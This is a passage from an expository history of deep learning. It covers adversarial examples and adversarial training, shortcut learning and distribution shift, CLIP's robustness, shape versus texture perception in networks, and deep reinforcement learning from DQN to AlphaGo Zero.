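After each step, Π moves any value that has passed its limit back to that limit. This attack is called projected gradient descent, although its steps increase the loss. Training then uses the attacked pictures instead of the originals. This requires more computation, since an attack of three steps needs three backward passes before the one that updates the parameters.

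An attack that follows the gradient of the loss could stop at a local peak and miss a much worse change nearby. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. It reached many different peaks, but their losses were almost the same, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other attacks using the gradient will not do much better. Isolated worse cases could still exist.

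Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for digits classified 89% of pictures correctly, and their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, classified 46% correctly. Resisting the attacks took considerably larger networks than classifying ordinary pictures did, which suggests that a robust network must draw a more complicated boundary between categories.

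### Why other defences failed

Many other defences appeared at about the same time, and most shared a fault. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year, all of them claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven worked by leaving the attacker without a usable gradient. The adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attacks, which follow the gradient, could no longer find them.

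Some defences first clean the picture with a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran this step as usual when computing the output but ignored it when computing the gradient, reasoning that the cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original. Where a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a defence ran the picture through so many stages that the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem in terms of other variables to avoid this.

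These attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Under attack, the six were 0% to 9% accurate when used alone, and the seventh was 55% accurate. Of the two defences that did not hide their gradients, Mądry's form of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, in line with its designers' claims, and a variant of adversarial training kept 15% against changes about half as large.

The re-tests also produced useful signs that an attack is faulty. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can always succeed by replacing it with another, so if an unlimited attack fails, the attack is faulty and its failure is no evidence for the defence. It is equally suspicious if one big step works better than many small ones, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Even when the attacks are sound, a list of failed ones can't establish that a defence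 works, because a single successful attack would refute it.

Adversarial training held up in the re-tests, but it was not a general solution. Athalye and colleagues point out that a network trained only against small changes to every pixel has limited resistance to other kinds of changes, such as large changes to a few pixels.

### What robustness costs

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, although it had slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, using figures from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under a standard set of four attacks.

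The fairest comparison is between each robust network and an ordinary network of the same design. The 30 robust networks trained on ImageNet were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 8.5 percentage points. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, though Bunzel had to compare more than half of those networks with ordinary ones of a closely related design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the loss was 17.5 points. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

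The average gap on ImageNet between robust networks and the best ordinary classifier of any design was 17.9 points. Part of that gap comes from the best classifiers' newer designs and, for some, far more training data, rather than from robustness. Someone choosing between the two kinds of network still faces the whole gap.

### Flaws of the model, or features of the data

Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. On one view, they exploit flaws in the trained network, which responds to patterns that have nothing to do with the object. The linear explanation is one version of this view. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a rival version, which traces the problem to a boundary between categories that tilts too close to the pictures.

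*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. Photographs of cats may share faint regularities that people can't see but that help to predict the label "cat", in new photographs as well as in the training data. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them. An adversarial change then adds the faint patterns of another category without altering anything a person would notice.

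Their main experiment tested this. They altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, for example labelling a dog as a cat, and then they gave the photograph that wrong label. To a person, nearly every label in the new training set looked wrong, but a fresh network trained on it classified unaltered test photographs far better than chance. The network could not have learned to recognise cats from the visible dogs, so the invisible alterations must have carried information that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

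This is strong evidence that some adversarial changes work through real patterns. It doesn't show that all of them do, and a network could also have flaws. The idea has precedents in work on ordinary images. The classifiers that Torralba and Efros studied relied on real regularities found in only one collection of images, and later networks relied on textures and backgrounds that people would ignore.

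If adversarial examples are only flaws, a better training method could remove them without reducing accuracy. If networks instead use real but fragile patterns, a robust network must give up some useful information and should be less accurate on ordinary pictures. The losses that Bunzel measured fit the second prediction, but they don't settle the matter, because the robust task is also harder to learn, as Mądry's need for larger networks showed. More data and larger networks might recover some of the loss.

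### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In Bunzel's comparison of work up to 2024, the best network for CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.3% of pictures under attack. The second figure is a large advance on the 46% reached in 2017 against changes of the same size. But changes too small to matter to a person still turn a right answer into a wrong one on about 18% of the pictures, in a task with only ten categories.

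ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually allow changes only half as large, 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four of the strongest robust classifiers. The best of them, Swin-L, correctly classified 79.7% of ordinary pictures and 62.3% of attacked ones, in a sample of 1,000. These scores count only the first guess, so they are not comparable with the contest's top-5 error rates.

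Reznik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether robust networks classify pictures as people do. If networks differed from people only in relying on fragile patterns, robust networks should come close to human judgment. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed. For instance, Swin-L classified one picture as a lion, while another network classified it as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

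The choices of other participants predicted a person's answer with about 86% accuracy, whereas each network predicted it about half the time (between 48.6% and 51.3%). The test's design forced the networks' average to be 50%, because the two networks gave opposite answers on every picture made for them, so any human answer agreed with exactly one. A finer analysis that also accounted for how confident the networks and the people were found a weak match with human judgment for the two convolutional networks. In a fairer test, 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These pictures were still chosen to be difficult for robust networks, so the gap may be smaller on everyday photographs.

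Models that take both images and text have the same weakness. Many of them contain a vision encoder, a network that converts the picture into numbers for the language model. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) follows the gradient through the encoder alone, which takes less computation than following it through the whole model. The paper concludes that current models remain vulnerable.

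Adversarial training can make an encoder worse at handling natural variation in pictures. CLIP, a common choice of encoder, learned to match pictures with their captions, and researchers have used adversarial training to make robust versions of it. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared robust and ordinary CLIP on difficult pictures with natural variation rather than calculated changes. The robust version did worse in most cases across classification, outlining objects and answering questions.

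These models also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking them. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 133 settings of blur, noise, weather effects and geometric distortion to the pictures in two tests for image-and-text models. A mild blur, like looking through textured glass, lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average on one of the tests, and the worst distortions lowered it by up to 34. How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy, as slight shifts in pixel positions often lowered it more than severe changes in colour or brightness.

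## From 2018: shortcuts, and performance on data unlike the training set

An adversarial example is an input that someone has calculated to make a model fail. By 2018 researchers were also collecting failures on ordinary inputs that happened to differ from the training data. These failures were central to the case against deep learning.

### The critics' case in 2018

At the start of 2018, Marcus made ten criticisms of deep learning and suggested that progress might soon stall. He argued that networks need too much data, transfer poorly to new problems, treat a sentence as a flat string of words, and make little use of existing knowledge such as the laws of physics. He accepted that deep learning excels at sorting inputs into fixed categories when data are plentiful and the test data closely resemble the training set. He wanted researchers to keep using it but combine it with other tools,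 including programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

He thought many of the ten came from one fault. Networks fill in the gaps between their training examples but fail outside the region those examples cover. His simplest evidence was a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output the same binary number they received, using only even numbers. The networks then handled some new even numbers but failed on every odd one, for example giving 14 for 15. Adding units or layers made no difference.

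The networks made this error because every even number ends in 0 in binary, so they had learned to end every answer with 0. The rules "copy the number" and "copy the number but end with 0" fit the training data equally well. Marcus argued that people generalise in the first way, and that nothing in the method made the networks do so.

Marcus also cited tests of newer systems. When Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to passages that sixteen models had to answer questions about, the models' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. He also cited Lake and Baroni, who trained networks to carry out commands such as "jump around left twice". The best network got 99.9% of new commands right when they were similar to those in training, but only 20.8% when they were longer than any in training. Networks whose training included "jump" only on its own almost always failed at "turn right and jump".

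Yann LeCun had debated Marcus at New York University in October 2017, where he argued that machines should learn their structure from data, with as little as possible built in. Geoffrey Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that he expected deep learning to be able to do everything, but only after quite a few conceptual breakthroughs. Both acknowledged the weaknesses in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), where they and Bengio wrote that supervised learning needs too much labelled data and that people cope with changed conditions far better than current systems do. They disagreed with Marcus mainly about the remedy, which they expected to come from better neural networks.

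Some of the complaints are now outdated. Marcus wrote that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, but language models could answer such questions within a few years. Lake and Baroni themselves reported in 2023 that a standard network could pass the "jump" test almost perfectly after practice on many small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. The complaint about data unlike the training set has lasted longer, and researchers soon described the problem more precisely.

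### How a network learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels with 1,000 photographs. In 950 of them the cow stands on grass or the camel on sand, and in the other 50 the backgrounds are swapped. A rule that uses only the background gets 95% right. It also gets about 95% on a test set drawn from the same collection, so the test doesn't reveal the shortcut. On photographs with 95% of the cows on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the same rule gets 5%.

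A rule based on the animal would be right every time. Gradient descent tends to find the background first because the size of an update depends on how strong a feature's signal is, as well as on how often the feature is right. A model with two weights is enough to see this:

score for "cow" = w_b · b + w_s · s

Here b is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The animal's shape is harder to extract from pixels than the colour of the ground, so suppose its signal is a tenth as strong: s is 0.1 for a cow and −0.1 for a camel. Both weights start at zero, and the model gives each animal a probability of one half. With cross-entropy as the loss and a step size of η, the first update is

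change in w_b = η × ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45 η

change in w_s = η × ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 η

The weight for the background grows nine times as fast as the weight for the shape. The background signal is also ten times as strong, so the background moves the score 90 times as far.

A model that used only the background would minimise its average loss by giving the usual animal a probability of 95%, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.20. Most pictures then have little error left to correct, and the update to the shape weight has fallen from 0.05 η to about 0.01 η. With further training, this tiny model would eventually rely mainly on shape. A large network can instead memorise the 50 exceptions, which removes the remaining error but does not help with new pictures.

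The outcome depends on the shape signal being weak. If it were as strong as the background signal, its weight would grow slightly faster from the start. What a network learns first therefore depends on what it can easily compute. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found that the preference for simple features can be extreme. Some of their networks relied entirely on the simplest feature and ignored more complex ones that predicted the label just as well.

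### Texture instead of shape

Before 2018 many researchers believed that image networks recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reported that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to shape and can account for people's judgments of it. Its networks also recognised silhouettes with about 40% accuracy, according to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*.

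Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict. As *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes, they used an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another to make, for instance, a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of those from people matched the shape, compared with 22% of those from ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet.

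A picture of an elephant-skinned cat has no correct label, so the result measures a preference rather than an error. In a more telling experiment, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same kind of network, trained on these images, classified by shape in 81% of the cases where shape and texture conflicted. A network trained on ordinary photographs had a top-5 accuracy of only 16% on the repainted ones, while a network trained on repainted photographs reached 83% on the ordinary ones. The design could evidently learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet did little to encourage this.

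Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network, BagNet, that added up evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels without regard to where each patch lay, so it could not use an object's overall shape. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was still 87.6%, better than AlexNet's. A high score on ImageNet therefore does not prove that a network recognises whole objects.

### The hospital in the X-ray

The problem had practical consequences in medical imaging. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from each of the other two sources.

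They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on images from both the Institutes and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Networks could identify which of the two sources an X-ray came from in more than 99.9% of cases, using clues such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every patient from the Institutes, with no other information, would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test.

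A lower score in Indiana could have had other causes, such as different equipment. To check, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that only the rate of pneumonia differed between the two sources. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the shortcut raised the model's score on its own test set, the only test that many developers would have run, but not in Indiana.

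### Word overlap in place of meaning

Language models also used shortcuts. The task in natural language inference is to determine whether one sentence implies a second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. A model that did this would wrongly answer that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

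The usual training set, MNLI, encourages this. McCoy and colleagues found that when all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the answer is yes for 2,158 pairs in MNLI and no for only 261. A model that follows the overlap rule is right on 89% of these pairs, so the problem is similar to the one with the cows and camels.

Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that was then among the best. BERT's accuracy on MNLI's own test was 84%. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the rule was right. When it was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, though guessing would have given 50%.

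When McCoy and colleagues added sentences like those in HANS to the training data, the models did much better. The networks could represent the distinction, but the examples in MNLI had rarely required it. This result counts against the claim that deep learning can't learn sentence structure, although somebody had to notice the shortcut before the training data could be changed to correct it.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

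In all these cases, at least two rules fitted the training data and gave the same results on the test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They asked what happens when the same network is trained several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used.

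In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies performed almost identically on the standard test, with an accuracy of about 76% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the pictures, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points. They also found that networks that graded eye disease equally well on familiar images differed much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

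A more extreme case comes from language processing. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's standard test, but they scored from 0% to 66% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

A developer who picks the copy with the best ordinary score is therefore choosing almost at random among models that will behave differently in use. More test data of the same kind would not help, because the uncertainty doesn't come from having too few examples. The developer needs a test on which the competing rules give different answers, and has to know which rules to look for. Marcus's even numbers had the same defect, since adding more of them could not have settled what to do with 15.

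### A rebuilt test and a trend line

Accuracy can drop even on a test set made to match the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test pictures by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equal to about five years of progress.

One suspicion was that researchers had been tuning their networks to the old test for years. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most on the new test, but the order of the networks hardly changed. The progress was real, since each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

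The drop came mostly from how the new pictures were chosen. ImageNet's procedure relies on the share of online workers who agree that a picture shows the named object. When Recht and colleagues kept only the pictures with the highest agreement, the drop disappeared. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a statistical fault in how the new pictures were matched to the originals. Only a few workers judged each picture, so some pictures got high scores by luck and entered the new test although they were harder than their scores suggested. Correcting for this explained all but about 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7.

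The comparison left behind a useful tool. If we plot each network's accuracy on the new test against its accuracy on the old one, the points lie close to a single curve. A network that does better on the new test may simply be a better network, with no special resistance to change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtracted the improvement that the curve predicts:

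effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

The function β gives the accuracy on shifted data that ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy typically reach. A network's score is its own shifted accuracy minus β, so a score of zero means that it loses as much accuracy as its peers. Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks and found that hardly any scored clearly above zero on natural shifts, such as new collections of photographs. Networks trained to withstand blur, noise or adversarial changes mostly scored close to zero on these shifts too. The few partial exceptions had trained on much more data.

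### CLIP, and the case for broad data

In 2021 CLIP deviated widely from the curve. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the best match, so it needs none of ImageNet's labelled examples. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-101, a residual network trained on those examples, which makes the two easy to compare.

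| Test | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Recht's rebuilt test | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| Objects in unusual positions and rooms (ObjectNet) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| Photographs chosen because they fooled a ResNet (ImageNet-A) | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because that test contains only pictures chosen because a network closely related to ResNet-101 had misclassified them. The other rows don't have this bias. If ResNet-101 is typical of ordinary networks, CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points on the rebuilt test and about 40 on ObjectNet.

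CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so the table can't identify the cause. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separately varied the amount of data, its variety, the captions used in training, the sentences used for classifying, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original text for over 460,000 ImageNet pictures and trained on it, which added almost no robustness. The variety of the training pictures accounted for most of the gain, and the other factors for little or none. The architecture is also an unlikely cause, since CLIP versions built on residual networks rose above the curve too.

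Variety in the training data might help a network learn better rules. Or the data might already include the kinds of picture meant to be new, since the internet is full of sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this by removing pictures from a large collection before training. In 2023 they removed the pictures most similar to the test pictures, and CLIP's accuracy stayed high overall. In 2024 they removed everything that wasn't a natural photograph, and accuracy on drawings and other renditions fell steeply. So CLIP needed training pictures of the same general kind as the test pictures, but not near copies of them.

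Radford and colleagues had said much the same about their own model. CLIP got only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits right, fewer than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels, and they found almost nothing resembling those digits in its training data. They thought CLIP did little to fix the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and instead avoided it by training on such a large, varied dataset that few inputs were unfamiliar. That is a large practical improvement, and also close to what Marcus had predicted for networks that stay near their training data.

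### Whole shapes in 2026

Larger datasets also weakened the preference for texture. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, notes that newer networks trained on much more data favor shape more, as humans do. In a 2023 study, Google's largest image network, with 22 billion parameters, chose the shape in 87% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, close to the human rate of 96%.

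But a network can classify an elephant-skinned cat as a cat from its ears, without using the whole outline. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, proposed that networks use such local pieces of contour and have no access to their overall arrangement. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, tested this with animal silhouettes whose parts they rearranged while keeping the local contours. The rearrangement made the animals harder for people to recognise but hardly affected the networks. Changing the networks' training and design did not make their behaviour human-like.

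Researchers disagree about whether training alone can fix this. Kayyam (2026), who works for the chip company BrainChip, argues in *CNNs Don’t See Shape* that in purely feed-forward convolutional networks, where signals only travel from input to output, the preference for texture comes from the architecture and more data won't remove it. The repainted ImageNet is evidence against the strong form of this claim, since the same architecture switched to shape when its training data changed. Doshi (2025) also found that standard convolutional networks don't join separate edges into long contours as people do, but learn to when fine-tuned for it. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* that networks trained on sequences of views of the same scene matched human accuracy at perceiving three-dimensional shape. These results don't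 establish that networks trained in the usual way will learn to perceive overall shape.

Models that combine vision and language have a related limitation. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the best of them, from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families, could easily describe an object's shape, texture and background separately. They did worse with shapes that have no obvious name, apparently because they retained little information about a shape beyond what a verbal description would contain.

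In September 2026 *iScience* published the broadest comparison so far, by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports that they edited 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others kept the details but removed the outline, by showing only a texture, such as fur, or by filling the frame with many small copies of an object. No network matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall shape was available.

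In another experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily. Most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail". These are all ImageNet categories and fair descriptions of the filling, so the networks had detected real information in the picture but gave it far more weight than people do.

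Networks trained on pictures and text together, as CLIP was, came closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the test disrupted the overall shape or presented it alone. So the variety of data that made CLIP much more robust to sketches and unusual viewpoints has not closed the gap between networks and people. The news reports don't name the networks, so it is unclear how the newest image-and-text models would do. dpa-AFX connects the result to driving in fog or at dusk, when people rely on rough outlines, but the experiments used edited pictures and did not measure performance on the road.

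## 2013 to 2019: reinforcement learning with deep networks masters games

While deep networks were changing image recognition, most work in reinforcement learning (RL) still relied on hand-designed features. TD-Gammon's success with a neural network had not carried over to chess, Go or draughts. Between 2013 and 2019, programs that combined RL with deep networks learned to play dozens of video games from the screen, beat one of the world's best Go players, and won matches against professionals at Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

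### Why the combination had been unstable

Many of these programs estimate how good each available action is. In Q-learning, Q(s, a) stands for the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best possible choices afterwards. If the estimates are right, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest value. The correct values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

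Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The value of an action is the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows. Q-learning moves each estimate towards the right-hand side, using its current estimates for the next state.

With few states, a program can store the values in a table and correct them through repeated updates. A video game has too many possible screens for a table, so a network has to estimate the values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explained why this was difficult. Most deep-learning methods assume that examples are independent, but successive screens are nearly identical. The agent also generates its own data, so a small change in the estimates can make it move right instead of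 left, and nearly all its new examples then come from the right side of the screen.

Another problem is that the training target contains the network's own estimates. An update that raises the value of one state usually raises the values of similar states, including the next state, so the target rises too. Earlier researchers had shown that the estimates could diverge, and most of the field had turned to linear models, which had better convergence guarantees.

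### DQN

Mnih and his colleagues at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built the deep Q-network, or DQN, to play games on the Atari 2600 console. Its input was the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, and each frame was shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. A convolutional network turned these into one value for each possible action. The agent took either the action with the highest value or a random one, to explore. At first every move was random, and the share of random moves fell to 10% over the first million frames.

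DQN used experience replay, an idea from 1992, to deal with the repetitive data. The program stored its most recent million steps, each as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and trained on random batches of 32. Each batch mixed steps from many games, and the training data changed only gradually when the agent's behaviour changed. The program could also learn from the same step several times.

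The version that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 added a target network. This is a copy of the network with frozen parameters θ⁻, which the program replaces with the current parameters θ after every 10,000 updates. The target y and the loss are then

y = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

loss = ( y − Q(s, a; θ) )²

Suppose the agent moves right, earns 1 point, and reaches a state where the frozen network's value estimates for the three actions are 4, 5 and 3. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the current network's estimate for moving right was 4.95, the error is 1. An update that removes a tenth of the error raises the estimate to 5.05.

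Without the frozen copy, the same update might also raise the best value in the next state from 5 to 5.1. The target would then be 6.049 and the error 0.999, almost as large as before. Both values could keep climbing without getting closer to their true values. The frozen copy keeps the target fixed until the program next refreshes the copy.

DeepMind tested DQN with and without its two additions, replay and the target network. In Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, DQN scored about 317 with both, 241 without the target network, 10 without replay, and 3 without either. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* also describes replay as critical. The version published in *Nature* used the same design and settings for 49 games, but trained a separate network for each on about 38 days of play.

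DQN beat the best earlier RL methods on 43 of the 49 games. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester on a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100. DQN reached at least 75 on 29 games and over 1,300 on Breakout. It scored about 2 on Private Eye and 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach the first key.

Random exploration almost never reaches such a reward. If a reward requires ten correct choices in a row among four actions, random play finds it about once in a million attempts, and until then the agent has no reward to learn from. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, started training games from points that human players had reached. This substantially improved results on both games, which suggests that finding the rewards was a large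 part of the difficulty. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) improved results more widely by replaying the stored steps with the largest errors more often. DQN with this change beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games.

### AlphaGo

Go was a harder problem because the benefit of a good move may appear only a hundred moves later. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. The same estimate for chess is about 10¹²³. Chess programs looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with hand-written rules, but nobody had found good rules for scoring a Go position.

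The best Go programs had reached strong amateur level using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and evaluates positions by playing many quick games from them to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how DeepMind's AlphaGo added deep networks to this search.

They began with supervised learning. A 13-layer policy network trained on 30 million positions from games on an online server, and learned to predict the human player's move. It was right 57% of the time on new positions, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by RL. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and changed its parameters after each game according to

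change in θ ∝ z ∇ log p(a | s; θ)

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and p is the probability the network gave to the move it played. The rule makes every move from a won game more probable and every move from a lost game less probable. Bad moves in a won game get credit too, but over many games they occur more often in losses. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

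A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a position. When trained on all the positions from complete human games, it memorised the results, with a squared error of 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game are strongly correlated because they differ by a single stone and share the same result. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. The error was then about 0.23 on both training and new positions.

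During a real game, the search used the policy network to decide which moves to examine and the value network to judge where they led. At each position in the tree it followed the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result so far after the move, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c controls how much the search explores. If c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, a move A with a probability of 0.5, 79 visits and an average result of 0.50 has a total of 0.5625. A move B with a probability of 0.2, 21 visits and an average result of 0.48 has a total of about 0.571. The search examines B next, although A has a slightly higher average result so far.

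At the end of each path, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. It then played the move its search had visited most often. The search worked better with the policy network trained only on human games than with the stronger one improved by RL. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one.

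AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, a result many had expected to be at least a decade away. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo was a burst of progress by the definition used here, since Silver and colleagues rated even its single-machine version several amateur ranks above any earlier program.

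### AlphaGo Zero: learning without human games

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed most of the human contribution to AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The new version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random parameters and trained only on games against itself. Its input was just the stones on the board, without hand-designed features. A single residual network produced both the move probabilities and an estimate of who would win, and the search no longer evaluated positions by playing quick games to the end.

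The main change was to use the search during training as well as in matches. For every move of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations and recorded the share of visits each move received. These shares, written π, became the training target for the network's probabilities p. The game's actual result z became the target for its estimate v:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the possible moves, and the last term penalizes large parameters. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but half of the search's visits go to that move, the update raises the probability towards 50%.

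Search and learning improve each other. The search finds consequences that the network missed, so it usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to make those better choices immediately. The next search then starts from better guesses and evaluates positions more accurately, so it finds improvements that the previous search could not reach. The final results of games also help correct the network's errors, because the rules of Go determine who won, whereas a Q-learning target depends on the network's own estimates. Training progressed smoothly, without the oscillation and forgetting that earlier work had led researchers to expect.

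After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It rediscovered standard corner sequences but later played new ones more often. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in training.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result as evidence that RL can do much better than systems relying on human expertise. DeepMind's ratings suggest a more limited conclusion. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning, a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days reached 5,185, while the program that beat Lee reached 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which used the new network design and training method but began training on human games and kept the hand-designed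 features, reached 4,858. Most of Zero's 1,446-point gain over the program that beat Lee therefore came with changes that Master shared.

The search also remained essential after training. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the complete program and slightly below the version that had beaten Fan Hui.

### AlphaZero: one method for three games

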